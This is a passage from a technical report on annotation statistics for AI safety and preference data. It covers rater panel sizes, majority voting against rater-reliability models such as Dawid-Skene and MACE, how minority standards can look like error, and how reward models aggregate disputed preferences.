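These numbers of raters gave the lowest p-value at each budget, but a smaller panel may also have passed the test. When Pandita, Korn and colleagues calculated confidence intervals at the same budgets, the intervals for total variation were narrowest with one to eight raters per item. So a developer who wants to estimate how much worse model B is, rather than just detect that it is worse, may do better with more items and fewer raters per item, even when using total variation.

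### Why more items work better for accuracy

Large panels can make accuracy less informative. On the item that raters call unsafe 80% of the time, with one rating and one answer from each model, model A matches the rater 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and model B does so 55% of the time, a gap of 13 points. With 101 ratings and 101 answers from each model, the majority label and model A's most common answer are both almost certainly "unsafe", and model B's most common answer is "unsafe" 97% of the time. The gap shrinks to 3 points, and the same budget covers about a hundredth as many items.

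Taking the most common answer hides model B's noise, just as a majority vote hides disagreement among raters. But as the number of ratings and answers grows, model A's total variation distance from the raters approaches 0, while model B's approaches 0.42.

Part of this effect comes from collecting many answers from each model, which a developer might not do. But Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, reach the same conclusion for classifiers that give one fixed answer per item. They prove that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label per item is the best way to find the more accurate of two safe-or-unsafe classifiers. In the proof, the correct label is the one that most of the rater population would choose.

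If classifier and rater errors are independent, a classifier's true lead shrinks when the developer measures it with imperfect labels:

expected measured lead = (2*q* − 1) × true lead

If the probability *q* that a label is correct is 0.75, the measured lead is half the true one. A majority vote of three raises *q* to 0.84 and the measured lead to 0.69 of the true one, which is 1.4 times as large as with one label. But spending the same money on three times as many items, with one label each, helps more because it reduces the standard error by a factor of 1.7 (the square root of three). Dorner and Hardt proved that one label per item is best when the budget is large. Their proof doesn't cover smaller budgets, but they also calculated the results for nearly five billion combinations of smaller budgets and accuracies, and one label per item was consistently best.

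The theorem can fail if items are expensive. Suppose writing an item costs as much as five ratings, which is plausible when someone has to provoke a chatbot in conversation. An item with one rating then costs as much as six ratings, and an item with three costs as much as eight. On a fixed budget, collecting three ratings per item instead of one therefore reduces the number of items by only a quarter. The standard error rises by a factor of about 1.15, but the measured lead grows by a factor of 1.4, so three raters per item are better than one.

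Dorner and Hardt's setting also gives no weight to minority views. A classifier that matches the majority on every item would score perfectly even if 45% of people disagreed with it each time.

### Smaller differences need larger budgets

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, ran an earlier simulation with numerical scores instead of labels. They fitted it to seven datasets, including Kumar and colleagues' toxicity comments, and made model B worse by shifting its average score on each item up or down by a random amount. They found that five to ten ratings per item are not enough for many common measures. One is mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean score for an item and the raters' mean score. Detecting the difference on this measure with 1,000 items required at least 25 raters per item.

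The size of the difference between the models affected the budget far more than any rule about panel size. The table gives the smallest sufficient budget for mean absolute error:

| Largest shift in model B's scores | Toxicity comments | Tweets about Brexit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | None of the budgets tested |

For the toxicity comments, halving the shift multiplied the number of ratings required by four or five. This roughly matches statistical theory, in which the number of observations needed usually grows with the inverse square of the difference. The figure of 1,000 ratings in *Forest vs Tree* applies only to a fairly bad model B. Two versions of the same assistant may differ by much less, and comparing them would then take more ratings.

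With a shift of up to 0.1, 100 raters worked best in six of the seven datasets. Five or ten worked best in the other, a collection of hate speech ratings. Homan, Korn and colleagues conclude that a developer who counts how often each model wins an item should buy more items instead of more raters. Their results don't clearly support this, because 100 raters also worked best for that measure in the same six datasets. With a shift of up to 0.2, between 1 and 50 raters worked best for counting wins.

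Both simulations treat every rating as coming from a different person. Homan, Korn and colleagues call this a key limitation, because in practice each rater judges many items.

### When the same raters judge many items

A strict rater is strict across items, so adding items doesn't average out that person's strictness. In May 2026, Pandita, Welty and colleagues published a follow-up that accounts for this. They resampled real ratings instead of drawing them from a fitted distribution, and compared two methods. The first drew new raters for each item, ignoring who gave which rating. The second kept each rater's ratings together across items. For DICES, it drew a rater and used that person's rating of every selected conversation. For the toxicity data, in which the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, it drew whole batches.

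To create model B, the researchers randomly changed 30% of the responses. Distribution error in the table is the average difference between a model's vote shares and the raters' vote shares:

| Dataset and measure | Raters not tracked: budget | Raters not tracked: best raters per item | Raters tracked: budget | Raters tracked: best raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, distribution error | 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 100 |
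| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 | 40 | 5,000 | 40 |
| Toxicity, distribution error | 500 | 9 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1 |

Tracking raters raised the best number of raters per item for distribution error on DICES from 40 to 100, and increased the budget needed for accuracy on the toxicity data fivefold. But the follow-up doesn't overturn the case for single ratings, because one rater per item still worked best on the toxicity data for accuracy, precision, recall and F1.

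The effect was larger when the models differed less. When the researchers changed only 20% of responses, 25,000 ratings were enough to detect the difference in accuracy on DICES if they ignored who the raters were, but 50,000 were not enough if they took that into account.

The reported best numbers of raters are uncertain. The largest number tested was 100, so the true optimum for DICES could be higher. In the toxicity data, each comment has only five real ratings, so a sample of 20 just repeats those five opinions. When Pandita, Welty and colleagues cut DICES down to five raters, its results resembled those for the toxicity data. Small panels may therefore have succeeded on the toxicity data partly because there were so few ratings, rather than because of anything about toxic comments.

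### Ratings for training on vote shares

A developer who trains a model on label distributions may need fewer raters per item, because the model can learn from patterns across items. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested this on DICES-990 by training a small language model on between 3 and 58 ratings per conversation. Kohli then measured how close the model's predicted vote shares were to the real ones, and how well its uncertainty tracked which conversations divided raters. The table shows how much of the improvement over majority labels each number of ratings achieved, where 100% is the result with 58 ratings:

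| Ratings per conversation | Matching the vote shares | Identifying contested conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 62% |
| 10 | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 93% |

Identifying contested conversations takes more ratings because a few votes are a poor measure of how divided people are. With two labels, three raters can only be unanimous or split two to one, so every conversation they split on looks equally contested. In a separate dataset with 100 ratings per item, Kohli found that the amount of disagreement among three raters correlated only 0.44 with the amount among all 100. With 20 raters, the correlation was 0.85.

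The percentages for contested conversations are rough because they are measured against the 58-rating result, which comes from a single training run. Measured against the 50-rating result instead, 20 ratings achieve 96% of the improvement. Kohli kept the number of conversations fixed, so the experiment can't show whether it would have been better to spend the money for extra ratings on extra conversations.

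### Detecting differences between groups

None of these studies shows how many raters a developer needs to detect a difference between groups, and Pandita, Welty and colleagues leave demographic groups to future work. For detecting such a difference, the number of raters matters more than the number of ratings.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether one group of raters calls responses unsafe more often than another. Each rater has an unsafe rate, which is the share of responses they would call unsafe if they rated a very large number. Within each group, these rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The true average rates of the two groups differ by ten percentage points, and the developer recruits 20 people from each group.

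Even if the developer learned each person's rate exactly, the standard error of the gap between groups would be:

√(0.2² / 20 + 0.2² / 20) = 0.063

The ten-point gap is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, short of the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance. More items bring the developer closer to this limit but can't get past it. The next table assumes an average unsafe rate of about 40% and treats each rating as an independent draw from the person's rate:

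| Items rated by each person | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 points | 1.3 |
| 50 | 6.6 points | 1.5 |
| 350 | 6.4 points | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 6.3 points | 1.6 |

A study of this size would detect the gap only about a third of the time. The developer needs about 63 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and about 250 per group to have the same chance of detecting a five-point gap.

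The spread of 0.2 is realistic for contested conversations, since Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues' model of the DICES ratings implies a similar spread. DICES-350 is close to the example, with 21 to 25 raters in each of its four main racial and ethnic groups. Its 36,400 ratings don't make up for having so few raters.

A developer could collect the same number of ratings from more people. If 1,820 people each judged 20 of the DICES-350 conversations, instead of 104 people judging all of them, every conversation could still have 104 ratings. If the raters formed two equal groups, a ten-point gap between the groups would be about 2.5 standard errors with 104 people and 9.5 with 1,820. The larger pool would cost more to recruit and train, and 20 ratings would give only a rough idea of any one person's strictness.

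More items help a developer find out whether the gap between groups of raters is wider for some subjects than for others. A rater who is strict about race tends to be strict about medical advice too, so most of that strictness cancels out when the developer compares the rater's scores on the two subjects.

Differences between groups can also cancel out across items, as they partly did for Goyal and colleagues' rater pools. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) therefore calculate how divided raters are on each comment separately. They then test whether a trait such as gender explains the division better than random groups of the same sizes.

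Their measure needs at least three people in a group, and splitting five ratings per comment between two groups leaves one group with two people at most. They conclude that 20 raters per comment are typically enough for a reliable estimate. That estimate describes patterns across a whole dataset, and the worked example's limit on generalizing from a few people still applies. On any one comment, 20 raters in two groups of ten can reveal only very large gaps, because the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 44 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided.

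## Majority votes and models of rater reliability

The panel-size calculations counted a majority label as wrong if it differed from what most people would choose. For some questions, such as whether a response gives a dangerous drug dose, a developer wants the correct answer even if most people would get it wrong. Majority voting finds that answer only under certain conditions. If some raters are more accurate than others, a statistical model that estimates each rater's accuracy can do better. Both methods have trouble with harm ratings when raters disagree because their standards differ.

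### When a majority vote is right

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a larger panel is more likely to be right if the item has one right answer, raters make errors independently, and each rater is right more often than not. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a larger panel does worse. The majority is right 35% of the time on a panel of three and 2% of the time on a panel of 101.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that standard preference training relies on similar assumptions: each rater has a preference, the task captures it, and combining the votes recovers a true signal when raters disagree.

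Harm ratings can break all three of Condorcet's conditions. There may be no single right answer, because raters who understand an item perfectly can still have different standards. Raters may also be wrong more than half the time on subtle problems. In Cecil and Freedman's study, for example, the first raters probably all missed many errors in medical answers. Adding raters of the same kind would probably have produced a larger majority for the wrong label on those answers.

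Errors are also unlikely to be independent, since raters read the same instructions and may miss the same things. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on four fifths of items, but only 15% of the time on the rest, which contain coded insults that few people recognize. Each rater is right 75% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, the majority vote of 101 such raters would almost never be wrong. In this example, the majority is right on about 80% of items, and adding raters can't improve this.

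Majority voting also counts a careless rater's vote as much as a careful rater's. According to *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), it was still the main method in practice, although models of individual raters had proved effective when items had few labels or the labels were poor.

### Dawid and Skene's model

The classic alternative comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in patient records, even when nobody knows the true answer. Their model gives every item a hidden true label and every rater an error table. This one describes a cautious rater:

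| True label | Rater says "unsafe" | Rater says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 95% | 5% |
| Safe | 30% | 70% |

Nearly all of this rater's mistakes are false alarms, so a "safe" vote from them is strong evidence and an "unsafe" vote is much weaker evidence. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

If the developer knew the true labels, it could fill in the error tables by counting mistakes. If it knew the error tables, it could work out the most likely labels. Dawid and Skene's method starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

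1. Use the votes to give each item a provisional probability of being unsafe. If two of three raters say "unsafe", the probability is 2/3.
2. Fill in each rater's error table as if these probabilities were correct. An item with a probability of 2/3 counts as two thirds of an unsafe item and one third of a safe one. Average the probabilities to estimate how common unsafe items are.
3. Recalculate each item's probability from the error tables and the overall share of unsafe items.
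4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

This procedure is called expectation-maximization, or EM. Each round fits the votes at least as well as the one before, although the procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

P(unsafe | votes) ∝ share of unsafe items × product over raters of P(this rater's vote | unsafe)

The same calculation for "safe" gives a second number, and dividing each by their sum turns them into probabilities.

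For example, suppose a rater with accuracy 0.9 calls a response unsafe, two raters with accuracy 0.6 call it safe, and half of all items are unsafe. If the response is unsafe, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is safe, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the response is unsafe is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, although a majority vote would label it safe. If only one item in ten is unsafe, the same votes give a probability of 0.31.

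It may seem odd that votes alone can show who is accurate. With two labels, independent errors, and raters who are equally accurate on safe and unsafe items, any two raters' agreement rate depends only on their accuracies, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1) × (2*p*₂ − 1)

In the example, the accurate rater agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. Two sets of accuracies fit these agreement rates. For the first rater, (2*p* − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so *p* is either 0.9 or 0.1. The other two raters' accuracies are both 0.6 in the first case and both 0.4 in the second. We therefore can't tell from the votes alone whether the raters are usually right or usually wrong, and starting from the vote shares amounts to assuming that they are usually right. Dawid and Skene's model shares this assumption with majority voting,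 although it doesn't give every rater's vote equal weight.

### Difficult items and careless raters

GLAD, a later model, allows for some items being harder than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide to using language models as raters, gives its formula:

P(rater is correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness))

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1 and 55% of the time on an item with an easiness of 0.1. Since even good raters are close to guessing on the harder item, a wrong answer there lowers their estimated ability only a little. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) also models how easily raters can guess an item's label and how sharply the item separates good raters from poor ones.

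MACE is designed to detect careless raters. It assumes that a rater either gives the true label or "spams", choosing a label out of habit without regard to the item. A rater's competence is the share of items on which they don't spam. Suppose a rater has a competence of 0.6 and always answers "safe" when spamming. Their "safe" votes are weak evidence because many are automatic, but an "unsafe" vote is decisive because, under the model, they only give it when it is true. A weakness for harm ratings is that MACE also treats a careful rater as spamming when they depart from the true label.

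### Comparative tests

*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) tested six models, including MACE and Dawid and Skene's, against majority voting on four datasets of language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Models that estimate something about each rater generally did better than the others, but those that treat every rater separately can overfit, mistaking chance patterns for real ones.

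The largest dataset has 43,161 judgments from 294 players of an online game, but half of the players labeled 13 items or fewer. With four possible labels, each player's error table contains 12 separate numbers, and 13 judgments are too few to estimate them reliably. One of the six models reduces this problem by pulling the estimates for people with little data toward the average for everyone.

Paun and colleagues had expert answers to compare with the models' labels, but they note that experts often disagree too. When people disagree about whether a response is harmful, there may be no accepted answer to use for comparison, so a model's higher accuracy on language questions doesn't show that it will improve harm labels.

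### Gains on preference comparisons

In 2026, Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid and Skene's model to helpfulness votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They estimated whether the true preference was for the first response, the second or neither, and discarded the pairs that the model labeled as ties. They then gave the remaining pairs more weight in training if reliable raters agreed on them. The table shows how often the resulting assistants beat a version of GPT-4 on two standard tests. All were trained from Llama-3-8B, a small open model, using MultiPref:

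| How the votes became training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Equal votes, without the pairs raters were least confident about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability model only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Reliability model and agreement weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The full method improved the result in 32 of 36 comparisons across two base models, three training methods and both datasets. Fifteen of the improvements were statistically significant.

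It is less clear that the gains come from knowing which raters to trust. On MultiPref, the reliability model labeled 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal votes, so the assistant trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. Dropping contested pairs may help regardless of which raters cast the votes. On Arena-Hard, removing the pairs that raters were least confident about did nearly as well as the reliability model by itself. Huang and colleagues argue that their method's advantage over this filter shows that estimating reliability matters. A better test would remove as many pairs from the equal-vote data as the reliability model removes, starting with the most evenly split.

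The HelpSteer2 results raise a similar doubt. Huang and colleagues used a version that doesn't identify the raters, so they treated everyone listed first for an item as one rater, everyone listed second as another, and so on. This gave them six raters, while Zhang and colleagues count about 1,000 people in that dataset. The positions show different scoring habits, which suggests that the order isn't random, but the reliability of a position is an average over many people. If the method works about as well without information about who cast each vote, much of its benefit probably comes from something other than identifying reliable raters.

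The estimates also need enough data from each rater. On MultiPref, raters' scores averaged 0.646, but a few were below 0.4, close to the 0.33 expected from guessing among three options. Huang and colleagues found that these scores were low mainly because the raters had judged very few pairs.

Other researchers estimate reliability while learning how good each response is, instead of settling the labels first. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, do this by adding each rater's competence to the Bradley-Terry model:

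P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−competence × (score of A − score of B)))

A rater with a competence of 0 chooses at random, and one with a high competence nearly always picks the response with the higher score. Shejole and colleagues report that their method gave better results than several alternatives and was highly robust to careless and hostile raters. *Efficient Bayesian Inference* (2025) similarly combines Bradley-Terry scores with rater reliability.

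Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, tested reliability weighting on comparisons of simulated robots' movements. They created crowds of 7, 11 or 15 artificial raters, most with error rates between 15% and 40%. Training on weighted votes usually produced better robots than training on majority votes, especially when some raters were much more accurate than others, as one would expect. However, the artificial raters shared one goal and made their mistakes independently, which may not be true of real raters.

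### Filtering safety raters

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested on safety labels whether reliability scores can find careless raters without removing sincere ones, in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. They used DICES-350, whose creators had flagged 19 of its 123 raters for low-quality work. They ranked the raters by three scores, removed the lowest, and checked how many of those removed had been flagged. The scores were MACE's competence, average Cohen's kappa with other raters, and a quality score from CrowdTruth, which rewards agreement with other raters but penalizes disagreement less on ambiguous items.

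A filter that removes nobody classifies 85% of the raters correctly, because 104 of the 123 were not flagged. MACE and kappa were more accurate than this only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and did best at 2% to 4%, or about two to five people. CrowdTruth's accuracy quickly fell below 85%. As the filters removed more people, the average ratings moved away from those of the unflagged raters. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters.

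The filters failed partly because they are designed to detect the wrong behavior. Most flagged raters gave much the same mix of answers as everyone else. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, which is less random than sincere rating. Someone who calls every conversation safe will often agree with a crowd that mostly says "safe", unlike someone with an unusual but sincere view. In a test with artificial raters who always gave the most common answer, MACE found all of them in DICES, but the kappa and CrowdTruth filters did worse than removing nobody.

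The DICES team reviewed people partly for disagreeing with others, so the flags probably favor filters based on agreement, but those filters still performed poorly.

### How a minority standard comes to look like error

A more basic problem is that reliability models infer accuracy from agreement with the consensus. When raters disagree about what counts as harmful, those who consistently apply a different standard look inaccurate.

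Suppose 80% of raters belong to group A and 20% to group B. Everyone applies their own group's standard correctly 95% of the time, but the standards conflict on 39% of items. The consensus follows group A, so group B's raters match it 95% of the time on the 61% of items where the standards agree, and 5% of the time on the rest. Their estimated accuracy is 0.61 × 0.95 + 0.39 × 0.05 = 0.60, although they are as careful as group A's raters.

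In the simplest version of the model, the weight of a vote is the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right:

weight = log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

| Estimated accuracy | Weight of one vote | Votes needed to outweigh one vote from a rater with accuracy 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 0 | No number is enough |

Three votes from group B have a combined weight of 1.22, about 0.4 times the weight of one vote from group A. If three people from group B call a response unsafe and one person from group A calls it safe, a majority vote labels it unsafe, but the reliability model with even prior odds gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.15.

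The model can therefore override a minority more often than majority voting does. Suppose three randomly chosen raters judge an item on which the groups' standards conflict, and each follows their own group's standard. Under majority voting, group B's label wins whenever at least two of the three belong to it, which happens on 10% of such items. Under the reliability model, it wins only if all three do, which happens on 0.8%. The reliability model's labels are more consistent because they depend less on which raters are drawn. That is an improvement if group A's standard is the one the developer wants, but the votes can't show whether it is.

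Full error tables treat some minority votes more fairly, but not the objections that matter most here. If group B objects to everything group A objects to and more, the table will show many false alarms. The model will give group B's "safe" votes heavy weight and discount its extra objections. GLAD can treat a contested item as difficult, and so lower its reliability estimates for group B's raters by less. It doesn't solve the problem, though, because it still assumes each item has one true label.

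Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, confirmed the problem in simulations. They created 150 artificial raters, put 80% in one group and 20% in another, and drew five votes for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, MACE, Dawid and Skene's model and two related methods all became worse at recovering the minority's labels, but remained accurate for the majority. MACE's competence scores also became a poor guide to which raters were careless. Across the simulations, the scores had an average correlation of 0.58 with how often raters followed their own group's standard. Ivey and colleagues warn that a developer could mistake raters with different standards for bad raters.

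### Allowing more than one right answer

Ivey and colleagues' model, NUTMEG, extends MACE by giving each item a separate true label for each group of raters, so a rater who agrees with their own group counts as reliable even if the group disagrees with everyone else. In the same simulations, NUTMEG's competence scores correlated at 0.81 with the true values, and it recovered most of the minority's labels.

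NUTMEG requires data on each rater's group and enough raters from that group on each item. Five votes per item were enough to recover 92% of the minority's labels when the minority was 30% of raters, but even 15 votes were not quite enough when it was 10%. Both designs average 1.5 minority votes per item, so the number of minority raters on each item probably matters more than the total number of raters. If a developer draws five raters at random from a pool that is 10% minority, 59% of items will have no minority rater.

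The model also assumes that members of a group share one standard, but demographic groups rarely do. In DICES, for example, members of the same racial or ethnic group agreed with each other only slightly beyond chance. As one would expect, NUTMEG's results on real ratings were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained models to predict how demographic groups rated text. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels produced better predictions than majority voting, MACE or the raw votes. For offensiveness, which is closer to harm, the methods did not differ significantly.

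CrowdTruth takes another approach and doesn't require a single right answer. It calculates the quality of raters and the clarity of items together, because each depends on the other. A rater's quality is the product of two scores:

rater quality = agreement with the combined votes on each item × agreement with other raters

Both scores give less weight to ambiguous items, which protects a rater who disagrees where everyone is divided, but not one who objects alone to an item that the rest of the crowd considers plainly safe. Such lone objections may be the most informative kind. Leaving them unprotected may help explain why CrowdTruth removed variation from the DICES ratings faster than the other filters did. Ivey and colleagues add that CrowdTruth doesn't model where disagreement comes from or produce labels for training.

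A third option is to identify groups from the votes themselves. In the earlier example, two careless raters with accuracies of 0.6 and independent errors would agree with each other 52% of the time. Two raters from group B also have estimated accuracies of 0.6, but they agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²) because they share a standard. Comparing low-scoring raters with each other can separate a minority with its own standard from people who aren't paying attention. Chhan and colleagues, who assume that more than half of the crowd shares one standard, use a related method to detect minority groups among their artificial raters.

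This requires knowing which rater cast each vote and having raters judge many of the same items. In DICES-350, every pair of raters judged the same 350 conversations. In MultiPref, if the items were assigned at random, a typical pair would share only a few. A model can pool weak evidence from many pairs, but a small group may still go undetected. Many public datasets don't allow even this pooling. Xu and colleagues ask developers to release individual votes, as HelpSteer2 did after first publishing only average scores.

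Raters can also agree without sharing standards. Those who always answer "safe", for example, agree with each other perfectly. A developer who finds a cluster of low-scoring raters still has to read some of their answers, or ask for their reasons, to learn whether they hold a view worth keeping.

### Choosing a method

Reliability models suit questions that careful raters should answer the same way. For example, DeepMind asked its raters in 2022 whether a chatbot had given financial advice, which Coyne interprets as asking them to detect an objective fact. Whether a medical answer contains an error is another such question, provided that most raters can recognize the error. If nearly everyone misses it, no weighting of their votes will reveal it, and the developer needs specialists. Majority voting is adequate when raters are about equally accurate, and it is safer than estimating a separate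 error table for each rater when each has judged only a dozen items.

When people disagree about what is harmful, a developer can still remove careless raters, but should identify them by something other than agreement with other raters. Fleisig and colleagues suggest recording how long people take and including questions with indisputable answers. A rater who calls instructions for poisoning a neighbor harmless probably isn't paying attention, whatever their politics. Repeating items also helps, although a rater who answers inconsistently may be undecided rather than careless.

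Statistics alone give a developer little basis for weighting one rater's standard above another's when both raters pass such checks. The developer can train on the separate labels, or openly choose a single standard and record who disagreed. Xu and colleagues compare the second option to a court, which issues one binding ruling and publishes the dissenting opinions with it.

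## What aggregation does to reward models and classifiers

Training a model on raters' votes combines them, even if the developer keeps every vote separate. A reward model gives each response one score, so the votes of raters who disagree all affect that score.

### How pooled comparisons become a ranking

The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other:

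P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A one-point gap raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a two-point gap raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to the raters' choices as closely as possible. The formula has no variable for the rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't visible to the model, such as who the rater was or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful or the more harmless response.

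They prove that a model trained on pooled choices ranks responses by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average win rate against the other responses. Suppose 60% of raters rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate, all votes | Average win rate, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
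| A | n/a | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1 |
| B | 40% | n/a | 100% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 40% | 0% | n/a | 0.2 | 0 |

B gets the highest score if the developer trains on all the votes, but A does if the developer first takes a majority vote on each pair. (The paper's count also includes a tie between each response and itself, which gives B 0.63 and A 0.57.) Both results are defensible, because most raters like A best, but the other 40% like it least and nobody ranks B last.

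The fitted model also mispredicts some of the vote shares. Bradley-Terry scores for this example are about 0 for B, −0.31 for A and −1.55 for C, which imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when 60% actually prefer A to B. No set of three scores can reproduce all three vote shares.

B wins only because C is in the data. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40, so adding a response that nobody ranks first can change which of the other two the model favors. The larger group could make A win by claiming to rank A first, C second and B third, which would lower B's average win rate to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences like this, although paid raters would find it hard to coordinate.

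The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of responses is compared equally often, and that the model can give any response any score. Real reward models are trained on a few responses to each request and generalize from one request to another, so the theorem describes a tendency rather than predicting particular scores.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly high-income students. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain ten. The average gain is 1.2 units (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but 80% of the votes are against mentioning the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method based only on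 comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit. They also warn against giving too much weight to people with the most extreme preferences.

If hidden factors add only random noise, independent and of the same kind for every response, the model generally still ranks responses by average benefit. The ranking goes wrong when a group of raters differs systematically from the rest, as the low-income students do.

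### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(rater prefers A to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, called categorical, predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

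Comparisons can reveal the range of raters' opinions about a response. A mediocre response beats most bad responses and loses to most good ones, whereas a response that half of raters love and half hate wins about half of its comparisons with good and bad responses alike. The model can distinguish these patterns if it is trained on enough comparisons involving similar responses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, without giving the models labels for which comparisons were about helpfulness and which were about harm. They then scored pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer.

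| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
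| Categorical, by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When responses were ranked by their mean predicted scores, the new models ranked the harmful response higher more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from ranking responses by the 1st percentile, a score near the bottom of the predicted range. A response that is both very helpful and very harmful has a wide range, so its 1st percentile is low. The best version ranked the harmful response higher nearly half as often as the standard model did, but its helpfulness accuracy was two points lower.

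The experiment tested reward models but not assistants trained with them. The hidden context was a difference in instructions, so the results don't show how well the method handles raters who answer the same question differently.

### Disputed pairs get decisive scores

Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on real disagreements between raters. They counted a pair of responses as disputed if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 are disputed. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 other pairs.

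The MultiPref model trained on majority labels was as confident about disputed pairs as about agreed ones. On average, it gave the response it favored an 80% chance of winning on disputed pairs and 79% on pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice. This would be expected, since a three-to-one vote and a unanimous vote produce the same majority label. A HelpSteer2 model trained to predict helpfulness scores directly distinguished disputed pairs somewhat better, with an average gap between its two scores of 1.57 points on agreed pairs and 1.22 on disputed ones.

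Training on every vote should help, because a three-to-one split then pulls the predicted probability toward 75%. It did make the models less confident, but they still couldn't tell which pairs were disputed. The detection columns below show how often a model rates a randomly chosen disputed pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
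|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Normal distribution, Siththaranjan and colleagues' training method | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Normal distribution, Zhang and colleagues' training method | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Distribution over the five helpfulness scores | n/a | n/a | 65.9% | 0.65 |

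The definition of a disputed pair may explain why the Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing. It requires at least one strong preference, so the two responses probably differ in some obvious way, such as length. People can disagree about such a difference, and it can also lead the models to score the responses far apart.

Zhang and colleagues' training method does better than the earlier one partly because it uses ties and distinguishes slight from strong preferences. But even with the best detection score, 0.65, the model orders about a third of such comparisons wrongly. That is accurate enough for choosing which pairs to show to more raters, but not for replacing the raters.

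### Hateful, offensive or normal

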